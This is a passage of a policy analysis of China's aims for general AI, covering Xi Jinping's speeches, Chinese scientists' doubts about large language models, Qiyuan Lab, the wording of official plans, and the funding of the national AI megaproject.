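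Adoption alone doesn't explain why Xi asked for basic theory, since hospitals and steel mills can use existing models without it. But he didn't say what China should be the first to build, and Xinhua's summary contains nothing about general AI.

Xi speaks differently about AI to foreign audiences. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). The two speeches are compatible, because a country can want both to lead and to have others follow it.

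Some prominent scientists care less about being first. Mu-ming Poo (Pu Muming), the neuroscientist who expects an LLM to serve as a robot's brain, said in Liberation Daily's *Mu-ming Poo* (2025) that DeepSeek's R1 model was exceptionally fast development "from 1 to 100" rather than an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1", and that such development may matter more.

At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said he was confident that Chinese teams can copy what others have shown to work. But he saw a weakness in how few Chinese researchers will risk working on problems such as long-term memory, because nobody knows whether they can be solved. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks.

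Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, argues for funding institutes like his own to take those bets. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, a 2026 interview, he says that companies prefer proven methods, while a professor may need a year to raise the money for a large system. He argues that an institute with stable funding can test an unproven idea and leave companies to industrialise it. This is a common argument for public research, and it doesn't depend on AGI being near.

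### Self-reliance and growth

At the 2025 Politburo session, Xi also said China should concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and build a combined system that is "autonomously controllable", meaning no foreign supplier can cut it off. He told officials to face the country's "disparities head-on".

American limits on chip sales to China explain much of the concern. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at the January 2026 summit that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said his own team used most of its computing power to meet delivery commitments, while American laboratories devoted a huge amount of theirs to research on their next models. In July 2026 Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was probably referring to the chip controls, though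 he named no country.

Xi also gave an economic reason in the same speech. He called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and valued China's core "smart economy" industries at a trillion yuan or more. He also said AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one, which helps explain official interest in robots.

One of his economic arguments does favour more general AI. In April 2025 he wanted AI to change how scientists work and to speed up discoveries "in every field". A program that inspects welds can't do that, but a system that could read the literature, form a hypothesis and design the experiment would be more useful the more subjects it could handle.

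### Whose values

Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay controllable. In April 2025 he asked for laws, monitoring of the technology, early warnings of risk and plans for emergencies. In July 2026 he added that people should shape the values of AI "with humanity's common values".

Song-Chun Zhu, the director of BIGAI, includes values in the design of a general AI from the start because he thinks it has to find its own tasks. Nobody can list in advance everything it will need to do, he argues, and to choose among possible tasks it must prefer some outcomes to others. Zhu also thinks people will trust a machine only if they recognise its values as well as its ability, and that without such trust large models won't be safe to use in important parts of the economy.

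Hannas and colleagues contrast this with LLMs, whose developers usually correct bad answers and hope the corrections carry over to new questions. They cite a study that put the same ethical dilemmas to several models in different languages and found that even a single model's decisions varied widely with the language.

Zhu's alternative assumes that designers can specify the right values and that the system will keep them as it learns. Ensuring both is much the same problem that LLM developers face, and calling the values an internal "architecture" doesn't solve it.

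Hannas and colleagues infer that such a system would suit the Communist Party, which goes beyond what Zhu says. In the passages they quote, he speaks of human values and people's livelihood. The Party censors chatbots because it wants to control what they tell people, and it would want to do so whether or not it wanted general AI.

### Zhu on the struggle over the narrative

In January 2025 Zhu gave a more unusual reason for China to develop its own kind of general AI. He argued that the United States controls the story people tell about the technology. He made the argument in connection with a speech at Peking University. Yuan (2025) reported it in *Song-Chun Zhu*, an article based on an interview for Economic View, an online outlet of the state-run China News Service, so some of the wording is the reporter's.

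Zhu starts with confidence, which he calls an "invisible variable" in the economy. In his account, Americans present big data, computing power and chips as barriers no other country can overcome. People elsewhere believe this, so they invest cautiously and innovate more slowly. He says the same belief leads international investors to buy shares in American technology companies, which spend the money on research and pull further ahead. Zhu also blames Chinese social media accounts for exaggerating America's lead.

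He thinks Chinese companies made things worse in 2023 in the "Battle of the Hundred Models", when investors pushed them all into the same field and they rushed out imitations of foreign LLMs. He would rather China treated AI like the board game Go, in which a player can lose a local fight and still win the game. He therefore wants to change how the country evaluates and rewards researchers, to give them a reason to leave the crowded field. He wants "small data, big tasks" instead of ever larger models, and "world-class technology through Chinese thought".

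As part of his programme, he suggests that large computer simulations of society could let officials test policies before adopting them, and so find a model of governance that suits China. This would be a political use of general AI, separate from economic growth or military power.

The part about investment is plausible, since beliefs about who will win affect where money goes, and American companies have raised far more than Chinese ones. But Zhu gives no estimate of how much of the gap comes from lost confidence. The shortage of chips is also real, so a Chinese laboratory that stopped believing in the American story would still have a fraction of the computing power of an American one.

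DeepSeek released R1 later that month, showing that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models. Poo remarked that R1 had cost far less to train than the leading LLMs. Zhu could fairly say that the barriers were lower than they had looked, but R1 was itself an LLM, so it did not support his claim that China needed a different approach.

It is also unclear how far Zhu speaks for the state. He sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but doesn't decide policy. He and Xi both used the official phrase for self-reliance (自立自强), but Xi applied it to AI in general and to chips and software, while Zhu also applied it to theories and ideas. His argument is evidence of what an influential scientist can publish in state media and how scientists appeal for official support.

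In an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, which Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reproduces, Zhu says that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise funds and attract attention. That may be true of some of them, but Zhu directs an institute that works on small-data methods, so he also gains if officials come to believe that big data and computing power matter less than Americans say.

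### Why several scientists doubt that LLMs are enough

Hannas and colleagues collected statements from leading Chinese scientists who thought LLMs alone would not lead to general AI. The scientists disagree with one another more than this summary suggests.

**Song-Chun Zhu** argues most firmly that developers cannot reach general AI by enlarging existing models. He compares China's progress on LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He says LLMs lack a cognitive architecture, are weak at causal and mathematical reasoning, and have inner workings that nobody can interpret. In VnExpress' *‘I have to do it’*, he likens LLMs to parrots, which mimic, and AGI to a crow, which works out how to get what it wants.

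Zhu's slogan about small data contrasts his approach with how developers train LLMs, which uses trillions of fragments of text for one simple task, predicting the next fragment. He wants a system that learns from few examples and takes on an unlimited range of tasks, so he trains his agents in a simulated world.

**Zeng Yi**, who leads the BrainCog project, wants AI to copy the structure of the human brain and the way it evolved. He is building a platform for general AI out of spiking neural networks. His reasons are partly ethical, since he believes only this approach will produce AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans".

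**Tang Jie**, who builds LLMs as the founder of Zhipu, told an interviewer that making models larger "still has a long way to go" but does not guarantee general AI. He thinks human-level AI must have a place in the physical world. He also thinks studying the brain may suggest how to build such AI, though it needn't work the way the brain does.

**Huang Tiejun** previously described three routes to general AI: models trained on large amounts of data, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. He thought general AI would need all three combined, because LLMs learn from a fixed collection of data, while an embodied system gains new abilities by acting.

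**Xu Bo**, who directs the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and **Mu-ming Poo** call LLMs "a feasible approach for developing AGI" in *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence* (2023), and see no upper limit to the approach yet. Their main objection is that the models use too much energy.

Xu and Poo put the cost of training ChatGPT at about $1.7 million, and the cost of processing 1,000 tokens for a user at 0.177 cents. At those prices, roughly a billion such requests cost as much as the training, so a popular service soon spends more on answering users than it did on training. They also quote an estimate that replacing Google search alone with ChatGPT would take more than four million Nvidia A100 chips. The human brain, by comparison, has 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts.

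They propose to borrow from the brain in three places:

- **The network.** Developers usually improve an LLM by adding more units and connections of the same few kinds. The brain has many types of neuron, which connect selectively. Maps of brain cells and their wiring could suggest more economical designs.
- **The learning rule.** Most networks learn by backpropagation, in which the computer works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all. In one of the brain's rules, spike timing-dependent plasticity, a connection grows stronger or weaker according to which of its two neurons fires first. It needs only local information. Xu and Poo would combine such rules with backpropagation or replace it.
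- **The hardware.** In a spiking network only a small fraction of the units fire at any moment, and the silent ones need little computation. A spike is either present or absent, so the chip can add numbers where an ordinary one has to multiply them. "Neuromorphic" chips, which imitate the brain's layout, also keep memory and processing in the same place and so spend less energy on moving data.

Xu and Poo want to use these methods to make LLMs cheaper and more flexible. Their paper therefore supports funding for brain-like AI, but it doesn't support the view that LLMs are a dead end. In his 2025 interview, Poo predicted that the two approaches would converge within five years as the humanoid robot industry grew.

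### How the doubts have held up

Most of these statements date from 2023 to early 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's LLM, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

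Zhu's claim that LLMs lack mathematical reasoning no longer holds for systems built on them. A related argument by Hannas and colleagues no longer holds either. They wrote that LLMs had no explicit mechanism for reasoning and that no theory gave reason to expect it to emerge. Reasoning has since emerged in these systems, although there may still be no such theory.

A defender of the sceptics could reply that they doubted only LLMs used alone, and that developers now add training by trial and error, outside tools and large teams of agents. Tang described Zhipu's approach in January 2026. After users found that its GLM 4.5 model could not write a working copy of the game Plants vs. Zombies, Zhipu collected many programming environments in which a computer can check the result, and used them to train the model further. In this training, the model learns from the consequences of its actions,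 which is close to what advocates of embodied AI asked for, although the actions take place inside a computer.

The successful systems still have an LLM at their core, so this reply works better for Tang, who never dismissed larger models, than for Zhu, who founded BIGAI on the premise that LLMs were a dead end.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject because a computer can check whether a proof is right. The proofs are weaker evidence about work whose results nobody can check quickly, such as running a school or caring for an elderly patient.

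The objection about **learning from physical action** is still reasonable, but weaker than it was in 2023. BAAI's Emu3 model turns text, images and video into one stream of tokens and learns to predict the next token, as an LLM does with words. Its developers then added robot actions to the stream, so that the model could predict the next movement from a view of the scene and an instruction. In Geopolitechs' interview, Huang says that it matched specialised robot models on CALVIN, a test of long sequences of tasks. But CALVIN is a simulation, and real kitchens and building sites are much less predictable. Huang also points out that the training data for today's models contain little about how materials behave, such as whether a wall is concrete or glass.

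**Memory and continual learning** are also unsolved, according to Tang. A person learns from each day's work, but developers normally train a model and then release it with its knowledge largely fixed. Proving even a hard theorem doesn't require a system to accumulate experience over several years. At the January summit, Tang said that today's models still fell short here and in combining sight, sound and touch. He also listed self-awareness as a difficult problem for the future.

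The new results do least to answer the objection about **energy use**. Live Science reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. A mathematician might think the result justified that much computing, but it hardly shows that LLMs are energy-efficient. No spiking network has produced anything comparable, however, so brain-like systems promise efficiency but are not yet a working substitute. Zhu's complaint about data also still stands, because although the models reason better than he expected, they learn from vastly more text than any child reads.

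Of the scientists, Huang has changed his mind the most. In 2026 he said that the path to AGI had been found, and that it was next-token prediction with the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. He now thinks that this one method can handle robot actions as well as language, and that AGI already exists "to a certain extent" unless the definition requires self-awareness. He thinks the supply of text for training has run out, and he wants to train models on scientific measurements and other data from the physical world.

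Huang also disagrees with Zhu's complaint that nobody can interpret LLMs. He compares them to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew before anyone fully understood aerodynamics. He admits he used to demand the theory first.

Tang has changed his position less. He plans to keep enlarging models while looking for new designs with better memory, and he warned the summit that China's gap with the United States might be widening despite the success of its open models. He had just led Zhipu to a stock market listing in Hong Kong, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), so he has a commercial reason to continue with LLMs. In his CGTN interview, Zhu still presents his virtual child Tong Tong as the first real AGI agent. Zeng's position is the hardest to test against new results, because no theorem can show whether an AI is "meaningful and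 beneficial".

Even BAAI is still interested in the brain. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) reports that the academy's conference in June concentrated on agents and world models, but also included BAAI's first full-day forum on AI and neuroscience and a separate session on brain-like routes to the next generation of AI.

### The army and Qiyuan Lab

The Chinese government states its military reason openly. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) describes how the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritises the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare. This means fighting with AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and the networks that connect them. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* notes that unmanned and intelligent warfare had not appeared in an earlier five-year plan under Xi. The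 new plan also covers how the army passes its requirements to civilian planners.

Intelligentised warfare doesn't require general AI. A drone that navigates without a satellite signal, or a program that finds ships in radar images, only has to do that one job well. A general system might help a commander plan a campaign, and the army may well want one, but its commitment to intelligentised warfare isn't evidence that it wants one.

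Qiyuan Lab in Beijing is a closer link between the army and advanced AI. China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push* describes the lab using job advertisements, official pages and press reports. Liao Xiangke, a major general and machine learning expert, heads the lab and also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the National University of Defense Technology. The lab says it has 1,000 to 2,000 staff and that its mission includes "serving the national strategy". In 2021, the lab and a centre of the Academy of Military Science published a study of American laboratories.

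The lab has also shown interest in brain-computer interfaces. It set up a "bio-intelligence" department in early 2023 and has advertised for specialists in brain imaging and biological experiments. By March 2025 it was recruiting interns to work on the interfaces and a supervisor for an animal testing facility.

The purpose of that work is less certain. China Brief infers that some of it may be sensitive, because few current employees name the lab on recruitment sites. It also suggests that a central body coordinates Qiyuan and several similar laboratories, because their recruitment notices have similar wording and timing. Both inferences are reasonable, but employees' discretion and similar notices are weak evidence for any particular weapon. The job advertisements would fit research on medical implants as well as on soldiers controlling drones by thought.

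Even less evidence connects Qiyuan's brain research with general AI. In November 2024 Liao told a conference in Beijing that the lab's main focus was LLMs. So the stated priority of the laboratory with the clearest military leadership is the same technology that American companies favour.

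## What China's official texts commit it to

Much of the disagreement over China's aims is about seven official texts, which both sides quote. Four of them name general AI (通用人工智能): the 2017 plan, a Politburo statement of April 2023, measures that Beijing's city government issued the next month, and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The term does not appear in the official summaries (readouts) of the Politburo's two study sessions on AI, held in 2018 and 2025, or in the AI Plus policy. Officials can name general AI without committing anyone to build it, so the verbs and deadlines in these texts matter as much as the term.

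### How to read the term

The word 通用 (*tongyong*), literally "in general use", is hard to translate. Translators render it as "general", "general-purpose", "universal" or "common", depending on the noun that follows. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post by Heide for the research organisation GovAI, lists three English versions of the full term, 通用人工智能: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The Chinese characters don't refer to human ability, whereas English speakers tend to assume that "AGI" does.

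The surrounding words often help clarify what officials mean by "general AI". When they contrast the term with AI for one task or industry, the natural reading is "general-purpose" AI, which already exists. When they treat the route to general AI as still unknown, or connect it with research on robots and the brain, they probably mean something closer to AGI. Even then, they seldom indicate how capable they expect the system to be.

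Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so it is also sometimes unclear whether *tongyong* describes "AI" or a later noun.

### The 2017 plan and the 2018 Politburo session

The one mention of general AI in the 2017 plan depends on that decision. The six characters appear in a box of research topics, at the end of an item on big data theory: 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. The two translations differ because Johnson attaches *tongyong* to "AI" and DigiChina's translators attach it to "models". DigiChina's translators also made a small error, translating "mathematical models" as "data models", but this doesn't affect the disputed word.

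The rest of the plan favours DigiChina's reading. The State Council also uses *tongyong* to mean "general-purpose" or "common" when it describes computer chips, software platforms, a computing architecture, and technical standards that the army and civilians could share. Even if Johnson is right about the grammar, general AI is only one of several dozen topics in the box.

Johnson also relies on a passage about AI with "strong generalization capabilities". The Chinese word translated as "generalization" is 泛化 (*fanhua*), the ordinary machine-learning term for a system doing well on examples that weren't in its training data. Even a spam filter needs that ability, so the passage is weak evidence of an interest in AGI.

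The plan does mention human-level intelligence, but in a passage on "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which combines people and machines. There the State Council hoped for systems whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. So the drafters were willing to write about surpassing human intelligence in a public document, and they could have set that as a goal for general AI.

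General AI is also missing from the plan's dated goals. By 2025 the State Council wanted breakthroughs in AI that can learn autonomously. By 2030 it wanted major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, and a position as the world's main centre of AI innovation. Some of the research towards these goals might contribute to general AI, but the government could meet them all without developing general AI.

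At the Politburo's first study session on AI, on 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the field's "uncharted zones" and make "transformative, disruptive breakthroughs" in theory, methods, tools and systems. Johnson concedes that Xi didn't use the term for general AI but thinks the speech presupposed it. However, the call for breakthroughs repeats the first principle of the 2017 plan almost word for word. Xi was endorsing existing policy, and the speech is no more about general AI than the plan is.

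Johnson's account is inconsistent. He quotes the term from the 2017 plan as proof that AGI was an aim from the outset, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" AGI by name. The second statement is closer to the truth, because the Chinese characters for the term appear in the plan but probably don't refer to AGI there.

### The Politburo and Beijing's city government in 2023

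The Politburo used the term "general AI" unmistakably on 28 April 2023. In its readout, it called on officials to attach importance to (重视) developing general AI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, this was apparently the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi.

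ChinaTalk translated the term as "AGI" and noted that some Chinese officials had been using it for years. In 2019, for example, the newspaper of China's top prosecutors ran an article on who should be criminally responsible for the acts of "AGI robots". The author evidently meant machines that act on their own, which supports the more ambitious reading.

The setting supports the modest reading. The Politburo had met to discuss the economy, and the sentence before the one on general AI was about electric cars, charging stations and energy storage. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and the leaders may simply have wanted China to have a similar industry. Heide saw the statement and the local policies that followed as a clear shift towards the methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That fits either reading, since those companies sell chatbots and also say they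 want to build AGI.

Two official newspapers explained the term. *Economic Daily*, which the Party uses to communicate its economic policies, quoted the Politburo's statement and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". *People's Daily*, in the article that Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both use, explained it as "strong AI". A program can handle several tasks without being autonomous or creative, so these explanations describe more than a multi-task system. But neither newspaper required the system to match people at most cognitive work. The explanations therefore suggest a meaning between the two English terms, though they don't bind the Politburo.

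"Attach importance to" is also a mild instruction. The Politburo assigned no task, named no responsible body and set no deadline, and what followed depended largely on local governments.

Beijing's city government moved first, issuing measures on general AI and an "innovation partnership plan" for the industry in May 2023. Heide summarises both. The city called the need for computing power "urgent" and planned to pool and subsidise capacity through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center. It also planned to draw on capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A second partnership, with nine founding members, would supply training data. The city also wanted more research on making models follow people's intentions, and independent bodies to test models. Developers of models with "social mobilisation capabilities", the ability to sway public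 opinion on a large scale, would have to pass a security assessment.

Nearly all of this concerns large models, so in most of the two documents "general AI" means the technology behind ChatGPT. The exception is the item on "exploring new paths" (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-like systems. Improving a chatbot doesn't require a robot body or a simulated cortex, so officials presumably had a broader kind of machine in mind here, one that large models alone might not deliver. Johnson calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. That description fits this one item, but the rest of the package would have made sense for a city that only wanted a successful language-model industry.

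Elsewhere, the term soon became a label for applied work. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" that attracted more than 120 companies. Days later, Anhui province co-hosted a similarly named national contest for over 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who settled there. The contests' titles suggest that local officials wanted useful products and new businesses, and had adopted the Politburo's term to describe them, though Johnson counts the contests as steps towards AGI.

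### The Politburo session and AI Plus in 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025. Xinhua's readout mentions taxation and public procurement but not general AI, which the Politburo had told officials to attach importance to in 2023. The 2023 wording had clearly not become required in every speech on AI.

Johnson still finds a "tacit endorsement" of AGI in the session, for two reasons. Xi referred to "new generation" AI, a label that Johnson says has included general intelligence since 2017, and DeepSeek had released its R1 model three months earlier. The first reason depends on the disputed item in the 2017 plan. If that item is about common models for AI, the label doesn't implicitly refer to AGI. R1's release gave the leaders a reason to think about AGI, but it isn't evidence that they did.

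The omission doesn't prove indifference either. A readout is a short summary, so the leaders may have discussed more than Xinhua reported. But an unstated aim is not a public commitment, and lower officials would find it hard to act on.

Johnson says the AI Plus policy "codified AGI-linked targets", while Chan says it never names AGI. The policy text, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), supports Chan. General AI does not appear in its targets, its six fields of action or its sections on models, data and computing power.

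The numerical targets for 2027 and 2030 measure the use of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). The Chinese text uses the same word for both, 普及率, which describes how widely something has been adopted. China could reach both figures by putting today's models into enough phones, cars and offices. The goal for 2035 is for the country to have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" and "smart society", which doesn't describe a level of machine ability.

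Johnson's label "AGI-linked" depends on treating agents, and companies built around AI, as "AGI-adjacent". They may prove to be, since an agent that can do any office job would be close to AGI. But that is a forecast about the technology, and officials will judge their success by the number of users.

One line in the policy supports the view that the state is keeping several routes open. The State Council backs "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures in its section on models, but doesn't name the paths or their goals. AI Plus also mentions brain-computer interfaces, which Hannas and colleagues consider one of the routes to general AI, but in a passage on new consumer products, alongside the metaverse and 3D printing.

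### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) encourages work on AI agents, embodied intelligence and other techniques in its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. The same passage contains the twelve-character clause that has attracted the most attention, 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI").

The context here favours reading "general AI" as something close to AGI, more than in any earlier national plan. The plan's next sentence is about developing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside industry-specific ones, and, as Qian noticed, the drafters treat general AI as a separate thing. In that sentence *tongyong* plainly means "not limited to one industry", and a reader could apply the same meaning to the clause on general AI. But Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so nobody has to explore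 how to get them.

Translation can make the clause sound more definite than it is. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from a project on Chinese legal reform, translates it as "exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese has no word for "towards". A more literal version would be "explore the development path of general AI", or "paths", since Chinese nouns needn't show number. "Towards" presents general AI as a goal yet to be reached, while the literal wording would also suit a technology that already exists in an early form.

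"Explore" is one of the weaker verbs in Chinese planning. The plan's drafters also use it for introducing spring and autumn school holidays. For specific goals, they often give a number, such as about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power or 500,000 base stations for advanced 5G. They reserve their strongest language, "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs", for a list that includes integrated circuits, machine tools and biomanufacturing, but not general AI.

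The plan is also cautious about computing power, providing only for studying whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters. A government in a hurry to reach AGI by enlarging today's models would probably commit to building them, though the plan doesn't rule out a slower effort by other means.

**A firmer commitment** appears four chapters earlier, in a box on frontier science. The box's AI entry covers chips, software, model architectures, explainable algorithms and safety, but not general AI. However, its brain science entry ends with 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" implies a result, not just the effort implied by "explore". This is the closest any of the national texts comes to a commitment to make something general.

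It is still unclear what officials would have to build. The same box contains a plan for a 通用 quantum computer, meaning a universal rather than a specialised machine. By analogy, a "general" brain-inspired system could be one that handles many kinds of task without being as intelligent as a person. The science ministry's 2020 project guide had already asked for a single spiking network supporting at least five tasks, and officials could present a larger version of that as the promised system. They could also mean something much more ambitious, but the entry sets no performance standard, and most of it concerns brain function and brain disease.

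The two clauses help show what was new in 2026. Among the major national plans, the 15th Five-Year Plan is the first that clearly treats general AI as something for the country to develop. The Politburo had endorsed its development in 2023, but in a meeting readout rather than a plan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), a consultancy briefing, called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, and Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* repeated the claim. The claim is right in the narrower sense that the plan clearly makes general AI a development goal, but wrong if it refers to the characters 通用人工智能, which the State Council used in 2017.

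Trivium also offers two explanations for the cautious verb. Officials may doubt that making models larger is the only route to general AI, or they may not want to tie national strategy to a concept that experts still dispute. The first explanation fits the "multi-path" line in AI Plus and the promise of a brain-inspired system. The second would explain why none of the national texts defines general AI. Both could be true, and the plan gives no reason to prefer either.

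### What a clause sets in motion

DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists, calls the new five-year plan "a central orienting document" for policy up to 2030. A five-year plan is not a budget or a list of contracts, but ministries, provinces and cities write their own plans to follow it. They can use a clause in it to justify starting a programme, and scientists can quote the clause when they apply for money.

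In the 2017 plan, the State Council told officials to divide the work into tasks, name a responsible body and a schedule for each, and draw up yearly and longer-term programmes. Officials were then to review progress every year and at the midpoint, and adjust projects as the technology changed.

At least two ministries soon wrote their own plans. DigiChina's *Translation* gives the industry ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020, which focused on bringing AI into manufacturing. The education ministry followed in April 2018 with a plan for universities to improve their research and train specialists. Each ministry took from the national plan what suited its own work, so a vague clause can lead to very different programmes, or to none if no ministry considers it relevant.

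The new plan also changes how the state chooses and pays for research, in ways that could help unusual approaches to general AI. EUCLERA's translation includes the following:

- a larger share of "original and disruptive" projects in major national programmes and at the NSFC
- new ways to select and fund "non-consensus" projects, on which experts disagree
- more freedom for scientists to choose their technical route and spend their grants
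- competitions in which several teams work on the same problem, and payment after a team has delivered

Supporters of brain-like or small-data AI have wanted rules like these, because reviewers who believe in LLMs might otherwise reject their proposals. But the rules apply equally to unpopular ideas in every field, so they aren't evidence of a special effort on general AI.

Local plans show that numerical targets are the easiest parts of national policy to pass down. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set the city's AI aims up to 2030, including core "intelligent economy" industries worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90 percent for new AI devices and agents, which is also the national target in AI Plus. A mayor can report progress towards that rate more easily than show that a city has explored a path well.

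Other documents from 2026 contain little that is specific to general AI. Jiangsu's guide lists industry language models first under its general AI heading, and the national AI megaproject's June call covers only AI for science.

The brain-inspired system has a clearer route to funding than general AI. Its entry in the Five-Year Plan has the same title as an existing national megaproject, "Brain Science and Brain-inspired Research", and the NSFC invited applications for that project in the month the plan was adopted. Officials therefore already had a funding body and an application procedure. The clause on general AI names no programme, so ministries must decide whether to fit it into the AI megaproject, leave it to companies or do very little.

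Ministries may need more time to respond to the March 2026 plan. The education ministry published its plan nearly nine months after the State Council published its own in 2017, and at that pace a ministry would respond around the end of 2026. Its response would turn "explore" into a real commitment if it defined general AI, made one body responsible for it and set a date for judging the results.

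## How much public money there is and where it goes

The Chinese government doesn't publish a budget for general AI. It uses research grants, bank loans, investment funds and local subsidies to support work that might contribute to the field. Only the grants are documented in much detail, and they are fairly small. The science ministry published amounts for four of its funding calls under the national AI megaproject, totaling 2.4 billion yuan, or about $340 million (at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the rate used for all conversions below).

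State banks and state-backed funds handle sums hundreds of times larger. But they lend or invest most of that money and hope to get it back, and their announcements usually cover the whole AI industry.

### The AI megaproject

The AI megaproject and the brain project are the two large programmes in this field under "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", a group of long-term national projects. For each AI call for proposals, China's Ministry of Science and Technology listed the research tasks and gave a provisional figure for central government funding, but did not divide the money among the tasks. The table below therefore sorts the tasks, rather than the funding, by main aim.

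| Call | Central funding (million yuan) | Tasks | Large models | Brain-like | Robots and unmanned systems | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 2,436 | 75 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 61 |

Some tasks could go in more than one column, and the robot column is broader than embodied AI because it includes controllers and computing units for unmanned vehicles. But moving a few tasks wouldn't change the overall result much. About four in five tasks were about something else, mostly basic machine learning, chips and applications. For example, the ministry requested software to mark handwritten exam papers in 2020 and, in its 2021 guide, a system that could diagnose at least 30 poultry diseases.

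The grants were modest too. If the ministry had filled every place in the 2020 call, it would have funded about 60 projects, with an average grant of just over 9 million yuan ($1.3 million). That is enough to pay for a research team for several years, but far too little to train a leading model.

Funding also fell with each call, by nearly half between 2018 and 2022. This fits Chan's view that Beijing was in no hurry to reach AGI, although the ministry may have been spending more elsewhere. The megaproject's budget also covers more than these four calls. In November 2025, for example, the Shanghai government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) announced another round.

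Only one of the four calls allows even a rough estimate of funding for general AI. In 2022 the ministry set aside 40 million yuan, 8.5 percent of the call's funding, for up to eight projects by young scientists on subjects that included the theory of "more general" AI. The 40 million yuan is an upper limit for general AI, because applicants could choose to work on chips or computer architecture instead.

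The same call contained the megaproject's most direct support for the technology behind LLMs. In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the ministry offered to fund up to eight one-year projects on "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many uses. It wanted methods for training models with at least 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on a cluster of Chinese chips. Teams could take on part of the work and could win more money if they did well. They had to release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

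The ministry also hoped that a "cognitive architecture" would give these models broader abilities. Hannas and colleagues are therefore right that the state wanted to do more than make models larger, but here it aimed to improve large models rather than replace them.

The 2020 call included three tasks on brain-like AI, and the next two calls included none. The most likely reason is that the brain project was about to open a much larger call of its own.

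### Who pays the rest

The ministry expected many applicants to raise additional money, so a project's size is a poor guide to what central government spent on it. In 2018, teams working on widely useful technologies had to add one yuan for each yuan of central funding, and chip projects had to add two. The ministry didn't require matching funds for basic theory. In 2021, it asked most applied projects to add two yuan for each central yuan, and two farming tasks to add four.

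By 2026 the megaproject's new office required every task in its first open call to have at least four yuan from other sources for each yuan from central government. A team with 10 million yuan from central government would therefore need at least 40 million from elsewhere, and could truthfully describe its work as a 50-million-yuan national project.

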